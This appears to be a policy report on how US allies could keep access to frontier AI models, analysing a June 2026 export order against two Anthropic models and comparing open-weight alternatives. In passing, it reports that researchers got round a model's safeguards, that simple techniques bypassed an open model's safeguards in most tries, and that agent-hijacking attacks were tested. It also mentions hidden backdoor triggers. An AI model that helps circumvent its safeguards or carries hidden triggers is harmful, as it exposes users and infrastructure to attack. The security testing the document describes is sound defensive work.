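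Treaty allies have more to lose from American retaliation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that joining China's organisation is worth 3 to a country and carries a 10% risk of retaliation. If Kazakhstan would lose 15 from retaliation, its expected loss is 1.5, so joining is worthwhile. Japan relies on American troops as well as American chips, so it might lose 60. Its expected loss would then be 6, more than the benefit of joining. The *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls the two countries' economic cooperation "an indispensable part of our Alliance cooperation". Japan would find it hard to join a rival bloc on AI without raising doubts about its defence.

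The EU had received no formal invitation to China's organisation as of 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026), so its absence is not evidence that American pressure kept it out.

Allies can still hedge in quieter ways. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that South Korea, a treaty ally, has joined Singapore and India in preserving some freedom by delaying decisions, aligning with each power only on selected subjects and mediating between their rules. That argument predates both China's organisation and the American demand for exclusivity, so it does not show that Seoul could join both blocs, but it suggests that an ally can cooperate with Washington on chips while keeping its own position on standards or regulation. Allies can also use Chinese open-weight models without joining any organisation.

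Building joint models and computing projects without China would give allies a better alternative than joining a Chinese bloc would. According to Brookings, Washington might respond by attaching conditions to chip licences, tightening the terms of cloud contracts, using security ties to discourage participation or threatening tariffs on semiconductors. Allies could resist those threats more easily if they had already settled what Pax Silica allows. European governments that have yet to sign the San Francisco Declaration could ask for written confirmation that joint allied models and computing projects do not count as "duplicative". If Washington's concern is really China, it would lose almost nothing by agreeing. If it refused, the allies would learn a good deal about what membership means.

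## Assessing the June 2026 cut-off of foreign access to frontier models

American chip rules let companies in Japan, South Korea, Canada, Britain and the EU buy chips without a licence. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used the same body of law to restrict two of Anthropic's AI models and exempted no country. The order, which lasted 18 days, gave allies good reason to seek guarantees of access. But it is weaker evidence than it seems that allied bargaining leverage has peaked, because Americans lost access to the models too and the US government had a separate dispute with Anthropic.

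### How access stopped and returned

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use the models afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws | About 50 organisations, mainly American, plus the US government and Britain's AISI |
| 2 June | Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing Mythos with defenders | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, once they met its security requirements |
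| 9 June | Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Fable 5: the public; Mythos 5: a few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both | Nobody |
| 26 June | The department exempted a list of organisations from the ban on Mythos 5; OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 | Mythos 5: over 100 US companies and agencies; GPT-5.6: about 20 partners |
| 30 June | The department lifted the order | Fable 5: the public from 1 July; Mythos 5: US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |
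| 9 July | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly | GPT-5.6: the public |

Allies' access was improving until the order. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes the first group given access as 12 named partners, mostly US technology companies and banks, and more than 40 unnamed organisations. The EU then said Anthropic had offered it access after talks, and OpenAI agreed to give the European Commission its own restricted cyber model. The June expansion reached organisations in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, among others, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Anthropic chose them because of the damage an attack on their software could do. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect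 more than 100 million people. The company therefore had its own reason to include foreign organisations, regardless of what their governments offered.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards that block dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, got round some of them and had Fable identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive reportedly warned senior officials on 11 June. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports differing accounts of the next day. The White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing about a national security threat before then.

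When Amodei read the letter that evening, he called Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and told him it would force Anthropic to take the models offline altogether. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). If that account is right, Washington wanted to withdraw the models from everyone, not only foreign users, and export law was the quickest tool available. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had ruled out compulsory licensing of model releases, so officials had no obvious domestic power to use instead.

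The order also did less damage than people commonly assume. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few hospitals or companies can have depended on it. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and because the order named only the two new ones, organisations already using Mythos Preview presumably kept access to it. A ban on every American model, which has not yet happened, would test allied dependence far more severely.

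### How an export order covered people inside the US

The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds. A 2018 statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a separate rule covers exports that might reach military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had often sent such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but it had never before treated an AI model, or online access to one, as a controlled export.

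The order covered foreigners in the US because of the "deemed export" rule, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the US counts as an export to that person's home country. Showing a controlled design to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, for example, counts as exporting it to Canada. The rule does not treat US citizens or permanent residents as foreign nationals, but it does cover some Anthropic employees, who lost access to the models they worked on. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

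The legal basis for the cut-off is shaky. Someone who sends a question to Fable receives an answer but never sees the model's code or parameters, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has released the technology to them. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress would also hardly need the Remote Access Security Act if the department already had power over remote access. The department could answer that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which makes access nearly as good as possession. But the same rules exempt ordinary compiled software, even though a determined engineer can often recover the source code from it.

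A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the order a week later, so a court may never rule on whether it was lawful. The weakness of the legal case for the order gives allies little protection, because such an order takes effect within hours and a lawsuit takes months.

The procedure matters as much to allies as the law. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licences, but they don't have to approve an is-informed letter. The officials who deal with allied governments every day therefore had no formal chance to object. Allied leaders could not raise the matter with Trump in person until the models had been off for three days.

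### What Anthropic gave in return

Anthropic thought the flaw was minor. It tested the one attack that Fable had demonstrated, and every model it tried could produce the same attack, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate and asked for more, according to the official who spoke to Axios.

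The company also made four broader commitments to the US government:

- It will give federal evaluators expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will report serious misuse and newly found ways round its safeguards quickly.
- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a common security standard for the industry.

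*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the letter of 30 June cited several such promises. The letter also reserved the department's right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke them or circumstances changed. Anthropic had other reasons to settle. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in a private funding round in May, and it had recently filed for a stock market listing. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that open hostility from the White House could have spoiled the listing.

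Washington thus got more from Anthropic than it had before, while allies regained part of what they had lost. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), yet British users lost the model on the same evening as everyone else.

### Who got the order reversed

The security fixes and Anthropic's commitments were probably the main reasons access was restored. The company sent engineers to Washington, its co-founder Tom Brown went through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists, and agency heads gave their approval one after another. In September, Lutnick told an interviewer in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), "They've done what we asked." These accounts come mostly from American officials, who would rather be seen enforcing security rules than giving way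 to pressure, but the order in which users regained access is consistent with them.

American customers come second. On 14 June more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders, including security chiefs at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the ban because it was hampering defence against hackers. They argued that the ban could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, according to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026). The first exemptions, twelve days later, went to US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. This was close to what the signatories had asked for, but officials might have started with those organisations anyway.

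Allied governments pressed for access at the G7 leaders' summit in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Several countries raised it at the opening dinner with Lutnick, who had signed the order, according to diplomats quoted in Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*. The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", either countries or companies, access despite the ban. President Emmanuel Macron said he had made a forceful plea to Trump. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that he also discussed options directly with Amodei.

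There is little sign that this worked. The leaders' joint statement asked officials to study how frontier AI would affect finance, productivity and jobs, and reports of it mention no promise of access. When the first exemptions came nine days after the summit, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations. The letter also covered their foreign employees, so a French engineer at an American bank on the list could use the model, but a French bank could not. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. After the department lifted the order, Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its foreign Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

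Private pressure from allies may have helped end the dispute sooner without any public record of it, and the G7 summit gave Trump a reason to want it over. But if allied pressure had been decisive, the first round of exemptions would probably have included allied organisations, or a trusted-partner scheme would have accompanied the second. A warning from Amazon, by contrast, came a day before the order. Kessler denied that a phone call had caused the order and said the government had done its own assessment. Even so, the episode fits the record on chips, where American companies have influenced policy more visibly than allies have.

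The cut-off also supports Tom Reed's doubt that AI companies could protect an ally's access against a determined government. Anthropic obeyed within hours and got the models restored by meeting the government's demands. An ally that relies on a company to lobby for it should expect the company to settle on terms that suit the company. The June terms restored the public model to everyone but left foreign users of the restricted model until last.

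### What allied governments said and did

Allied leaders were angrier in private than in public. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset". Newsday (2026) reported that Macron called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, but also said it was good that Washington recognised the dangers of frontier models. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be at fault if it failed to diversify. Ursula von der Leyen praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, spoke more freely, comparing AI to electricity and warning that others could unplug it.

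The allies' actions were modest. Macron promised more money for French AI companies. France also cited the episode when it announced that it would replace the American data firm Palantir with a domestic supplier, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. The European Commission had announced its plans for more independence in technology before the ban, so they were not a response to it. While the order was still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concluded that allies would have to get used to being trusted partners only in some cases.

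None of these steps did Washington any immediate harm. Allies did not, for example, threaten to restrict supplies of chipmaking equipment to regain access to Fable. They may have thought such a threat would fail, or 18 days may have been too short to organise one. They may also have judged, sensibly, that losing a three-day-old model did not justify a confrontation.

The NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July gave them another chance. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, described European governments as frustrated at waiting for Washington to decide who could use Mythos, but expected the subject to be discussed only informally. That seems to be what happened, since the main decisions that Kacprzyk (2026) lists in *The Ankara Summit* concern mutual defence, Russia, Europe's responsibility for its own security and the arms industry. European members were trying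 to keep the US committed to their defence, which matters more to them than any model. Their silence on AI reflects those priorities and is little evidence of what they could have obtained.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. At the US government's request, it limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners, about 20 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says such a process should not become the default because it keeps the best tools from users and "global partners who need them". OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after CAISI had tested it further.

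There was no export order this time, and most Americans faced the same 13-day wait as foreigners. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that the government had given permission, saying that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies". About a week later, Kessler told Congress more bluntly that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. With the June order as a precedent, Washington can delay a release by asking the company to wait.

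This informality is a problem for allies because they can challenge a published rule or ask for an exemption from it, but they cannot appeal an official's request to a company. The confidential review framework that followed in August has the same drawback. Fortune (2026) reported that even much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who counted as a trusted partner with early access.

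### Leicht's case that access will stay selective

Leicht's essay *Cut Off* predicted something like this before the June order. It argues that three pressures will make frontier access scarce, and that each strengthens the others.

Security is the first reason for developers to restrict access. A developer whose model could help hackers or bioweapon makers will give it to defenders before the public. It will also worry about distillation, which helps some Chinese developers stay only six to nine months behind the frontier. A company can't recover its research costs if a rival copies its product that quickly, so it will want to know who its customers are and will restrict what unidentified users can do.

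The next pressure is the shortage of compute. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to supply to another customer, so a large foreign market is hard for a software company to refuse. But frontier models run on scarce chips, so serving a bank in Milan may mean turning away one in Chicago. Falling prices don't solve this, because the newest models stay expensive even as last year's abilities get cheap. In the bargaining formula, scarce compute raises the leader's no-deal value, since the company can sell the same capacity to somebody else.

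Government involvement makes both worse. Officials who control access for security reasons will eventually use that control for other purposes, such as winning a trade dispute. Leicht expects a typical model to go first to American security agencies, then to trusted defenders, then to firms that pass strict checks, and to reach everyone else a few months later in limited form.

Events since then best support the security argument. The first Mythos model appeared in April, and the public got a safeguarded model of the same class about two months later, in June. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. No government ordered the pause, and it keeps the newest models from ordinary Americans as well as foreigners. It therefore confirms that access is becoming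 more selective, but it does not show that allies are losing ground to American companies.

There is less evidence that scarce compute has limited foreign access. When Fable returned, Anthropic let subscribers spend only half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, and then charged extra. The company appears to have rationed access by price and subscription plan, and it announced the same terms for users worldwide. Leicht's suggestion that American firms might get first claim on scarce capacity has not visibly come true; the American head start on Mythos 5 had a security justification.

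Government involvement has grown as Leicht expected, but there is no good evidence that Washington has traded model access for unrelated concessions. The EU signed Pax Silica five days before the order ended, but the Commission did not describe the signature as an exchange for access, and the talks between Anthropic and federal testers explain the timing better. If Washington demanded lower food standards or a digital tax cut in return for access, that would support this part of the argument much more strongly.

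Congress could make the government's role permanent. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December. All three would place the regulator in the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. A public law with set tests would be more predictable for allies than an order sent by letter on a Friday evening, and it would also apply to domestic releases. But it would outlast the present administration, which matters to allies who hope the next president will simply drop these controls.

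Winter-Levy and co-authors expect restrictions to become more aggressive if progress speeds up, with allied agencies perhaps getting a higher tier of access than the public. Such tiering seems the most likely form of selectivity, and it would affect Leicht's three grades of access differently. An ally could keep commercial parity for general models, fall behind on restricted ones, and have to negotiate its government's access case by case.

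### How much the order should count as evidence of a peak

The facts about power support the pessimistic reading. Washington cut off every allied government, company and citizen from two models without consulting them, and it kept the right to do so again. Allies that could treat a cut-off as a remote possibility before June now have to plan for one, because any later administration can use the same procedure.

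Optimists about allied leverage point out that the order was short and hurt Americans as much as anyone. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter) also reports Macron's argument that nobody would buy American AI that could disappear at any moment. He is probably right over several years, and some companies, including American ones, began looking for backup models within days. But the risk of losing customers in a few years puts little pressure on officials who want a security flaw fixed immediately.

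The shutdown is poor evidence that American firms depend on foreign customers, because Anthropic stopped serving Americans only because it could not tell them apart from foreigners. Suppose, hypothetically, that foreigners provide $40 of every $100 a model earns. The June order would then have cost the company all $100. If it could have checked nationality, it would have lost $40. If it were also short of chips and could resell half of the freed capacity to Americans at the same price, it would have lost only $20. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on the company's ability to sort its users as well as on the foreign share of revenue.

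Companies' ability to cut off only foreign users is likely to improve. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals and to prepare to block them from restricted models. Developers also have their own reasons to check identities, such as preventing distillation. These checks make it easier to block foreigners without blocking Americans, which would remove the main reason the June order was so painful for Americans. The order's 18-day duration is therefore weak reassurance for officials, because a ban that American customers didn't notice might last longer.

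The order is only weak evidence that allied leverage has peaked. A security scare over a powerful model, or the earlier feud in which the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, could have led to it whether or not that leverage had fallen. If such an order had a 50% chance of happening after a peak and a 40% chance during a dip, an official who thought the two equally likely should raise the probability of a peak to about 56%. The failure to include allied organisations in the first round of exemptions deserves somewhat more weight, because allies had asked for access and Washington chose whom to exempt first. But this is a single case, and it concerned a model unusually capable of attacking computer systems.

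The obvious request for allies to make before the next order is an exemption like the one in the chip rules, which already exempt most of them by name. The June letter treated Japan and Russia alike. An exemption for models would let American companies keep serving customers in listed countries, perhaps on condition that they verify who those customers are. Nationality checks otherwise make allies easier to exclude, but under an exemption they would help allies keep access. If Washington won't grant one, allies could ask for notice. The executive order of 2 June gives federal agencies up to 30 days to examine a model before its release, and the same period before a withdrawal would let a hospital or a ministry move its work to another model. American officials described the June cut-off as an emergency and would want an exception for emergencies, so the most useful thing to negotiate would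 be who decides what counts as an emergency.

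## Measuring how far open-weight and home-built models replace US frontier access

Another cut-off like the one in June would matter much less if allies could replace the models they lost. Washington cannot recall an open-weight model that is already running on an ally's servers. Some writers, including those at the Austrian institute oiip, infer that an American refusal would do allies little harm, which is mostly true for ordinary business software but not for cyber defence. Even where allies have adequate substitutes, these do not by themselves give Washington a reason to keep supplying them.

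### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Replacing US frontier access with open models became plausible in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model close to the best that OpenAI then sold. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around that time.

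Chinese developers have mostly led the open-weight field since then. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, launched in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, went on sale on 23 October, and Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model scored 55 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra 53, so for a few days an open-weight model was almost level with the best closed ones.

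Anthropic then released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

Allies that distrust Chinese models have two recent alternatives. France's Mistral released the weights of the trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other coding tests, so avoiding Chinese models probably means accepting a somewhat worse fallback, at least for coding.

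### Two ways to measure the lag

One can measure the lag as the time between the release of a closed model and the arrival of an open one that is equally good. Alternatively, one can take the difference between their scores today and divide it by how much the top score rises in a year:

lag in years = (top score − open model's score) ÷ yearly rise in the top score

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a suitable scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines many benchmarks into one number, with GPT-5 set at 150. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024 and now stands at 174, which Fable 5.2 reached in November. An open model that scored 160 would be 14 points, or about a year, behind.

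The best open-weight model in Epoch AI's analysis of January to May 2026 was Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. When it came out in April, the top closed model on Epoch's list scored 157.7, which gives a lag of about five months. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the lag rose to nearly seven months. Measured against 174, K2.6 is 22.4 points or about 19 months behind, but that comparison is unfair because Chinese companies have released better models since K2.6.

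Epoch does not appear to have scored Kimi K3.1 Pro yet. The table shows what different scores would imply.

| ECI score of the open model | Gap to the top score of 174 | Lag at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 169, the same as GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 4 months |
| 165 | 9 | 8 months |
| 160 | 14 | 12 months |
| 151.6, the score of Kimi K2.6 | 22.4 | 19 months |

A score of 169 is conceivable, since Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. But it would be a generous guess, because open models tend to do worse on tests their developers have not seen.

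The two methods can give quite different results. Epoch found an average gap of 8 points between January and May 2026, which is about seven months at the trend rate. But it also found that open models took only four months on average to match closed ones. Part of the difference arises because Epoch counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model's score has to be strictly higher, the lag grows to six months.

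The rest of the disagreement comes from uneven progress. The division assumes that the top score rises steadily, but it rose by about 15 points in the 200 days between GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5.2, nearly twice the trend rate. By division, a model at 160 would be a year behind, but the best closed model on Epoch's list was still below 160 in late April, so the calendar lag would be at most seven and a half months. When the frontier jumps, the score gap widens at once, while the time to match stays the same until the next open release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), matched a closed model only 3.4 months older but was nine points behind the newly released Fable 5.

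An official preparing for a cut-off needs both figures. The time to match roughly indicates how long a country would wait to download a model as good as the one it lost. The score gap shows how much worse its tools would be in the meantime.

The choice of test matters even more than the choice of method. The LessWrong study found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch suspects that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively for public tests. The American testing body CAISI reported a clear case in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). On a well-known public test of graduate-level science, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 93%. On a private coding test that CAISI had built, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. A ministry that relies on public leaderboards will probably overestimate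 how well open models could replace US frontier access.

### What government testers found

Governments have tested several of these models themselves, so allies don't have to rely on developers' claims. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers the first test in the table, which CAISI ran. Britain's AISI published its own results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. The Kimi K3 figures come from TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

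| Open-weight model | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | 8 months behind overall |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | 6 months behind overall, 4 months on cyber |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI | 4 months behind on short cyber tasks, nearly 7 months on long attacks |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | AISI and CAISI | Completed 17 steps of a simulated network attack on average; leading US models completed 28.5 |

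Most official estimates therefore put open models four to eight months behind the frontier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months on cyber through most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be narrowing. But AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models could repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

GLM-5.3 came close to doing so by September. Anthropic researchers reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that the model could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). The security firm Irregular called it the strongest open model it had tested. However, GLM-5.3 completed only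 three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once and still trailed the leaders (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on cybersecurity. This doesn't quite support the argument by two House committee chairmen that one can no longer assume Chinese models are six months behind in this area, but they are right that the gap is short enough to worry defenders.

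Epoch's estimate of the average lag between open-weight models and the frontier rose slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026, while AISI's cyber results showed the lag shrinking. The open-weight record is therefore modest evidence against the view that allied leverage has peaked because alternatives are falling further behind. A lag that stayed above a year on private tests through 2027 would be evidence for that view.

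### How the fallback could fail

#### Distillation

Some of China's progress may depend on American models. Members of the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee reported that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Kratsios, the White House science director, made a similar accusation against Moonshot. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that the cyber results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 fit this accusation. Anthropic blocks many dangerous requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn a lot about coding and much less about hacking.

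If American labs stopped distillation, the lag would probably grow, though nobody knows by how much. GLM-5.3 suggests that Chinese progress would continue. It approached Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits within about five months, even though Anthropic had never sold that model to the public. Zhipu may still have learned from other American models that were publicly sold.

#### Computing power

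A large open model is fairly cheap to load but not to serve to a whole country. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2,800 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. Nvidia's H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 20 of them. That takes three standard eight-chip servers, which a bank or a ministry can afford.

Heavy use costs far more. 송 (2026) reports in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* that Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $2.11 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, while Opus 5.5 cost 2.8 times as much. A government that ran a million such tasks a day on Kimi would spend about $770 million a year and get slower answers. An ally that wants to run the model at home needs enough chips before a cut-off begins. Those chips are mostly American, so open weights protect an ally much better if the US withholds models than if it withholds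 chips.

#### Security

Running a model on one's own servers keeps the data at home, an advantage over any foreign cloud service, but hidden behaviour in the model is a harder problem. CAISI found that none of the publicly known attacks it tried could hijack GLM-5.2 when the model worked as an agent with emails, calendars and documents. CAISI's tailored attacks succeeded less often against GLM-5.2 than against other open models, but more often than against American closed models. Such tests can't exclude a flaw that only a secret phrase would trigger. That risk is tolerable in a tool that drafts letters, but much less so in one that controls a power grid.

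#### Chinese developers could stop releasing weights

Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, according to the House report. The report also found that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Neither step would disable copies that allies already have. AISI counts it as a benefit that a provider cannot change or withdraw a model that someone else is running.

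A downloaded model falls further behind as newer ones are released. If the frontier keeps moving at the same speed, a model that is six months behind today will be 18 months behind in a year. Mistral and Amazon could fill part of the gap, but Amazon is American, and a future US administration might restrict its next release. Allies that build only on Chinese models would trade dependence on the United States for dependence on China, although a supplier has less power over them if it cannot switch off the models they have already downloaded.

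#### American pressure

Congress wants fewer people to use Chinese models. In September 2026 it advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). In a report on 20 November, the House chairmen compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American alternatives.

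These recommendations are not law, but they could affect allies. A British or Japanese company that supplies the Pentagon might have to remove Kimi from its systems to keep its contracts. The chairmen also want Washington to set lasting rules and work with allies, so allied governments may be asked to adopt similar restrictions. They should ask for something in return, and guaranteed access to American models would be a natural request, because a promise to keep Chinese models out of sensitive systems would be worth more to Washington than most of what allies signed at summits.

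### Where a lag of months matters

American companies give the best evidence that ordinary business software can run on models that lag behind the frontier. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, could all buy the best American models but used Chinese ones for some of their work. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory as uses. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen model on servers in the US, and one assistant built on them handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The committees concluded that companies were adopting the Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier in performance.

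If these companies chose a slightly weaker model when stronger ones were available, a hotel chain in Spain would lose little by being forced to use one. A company doing difficult software engineering would lose more. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* describes a test of whether coding agents can make the judgements expected of a very senior engineer. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 16.7% on it, compared with 50.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 16.1%, so some closed American models would be no better than Kimi. But an allied software company that lost access to Claude would be at a real disadvantage against American rivals that kept it.

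Even a short lag can harm cyber defence, because defenders want to find flaws before attackers do. The organisations that received Mythos Preview early used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By September, anyone could download GLM-5.3 and get similar abilities. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

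Open weights are a poor replacement for early access, even when the open model is eventually just as good. Suppose a country needs four months to find and fix the worst flaws in its hospitals and power grid, and attackers get an open model comparable to the restricted one after five months. If the country has the restricted model from the start, it finishes a month before the attackers get theirs. If it has to wait for the open model, it starts on the same day as the attackers and stays exposed for four months.

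In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese open-source tool that ran on an open DeepSeek model. The House report cites the breaches as a warning.

Allies also can't assume that the best open model will be good at cyber defence. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data from the model's training before releasing the weights. That was responsible, but it could make the model less useful to a bank looking for holes in its own network. Allies should therefore focus their bargaining on early access to restricted models and worry less about models for everyday office work.

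### What home-built models would cost

Allies could also build their own models, but the projects under way are much smaller than the one Leicht thinks a true frontier model would need.

| Project | Size | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Leicht's allied frontier model | About $500 billion over four years | American chips and joint funding by many governments |
| EU gigafactories | About €30 billion ($35 billion) for up to seven sites | American chips and private investors |
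| Japan's Noetra | 27,500 Nvidia GPUs | American chips |
| South Korea's national models | Several competing teams, chosen by the government | American chips and, in at least one case, Chinese components |

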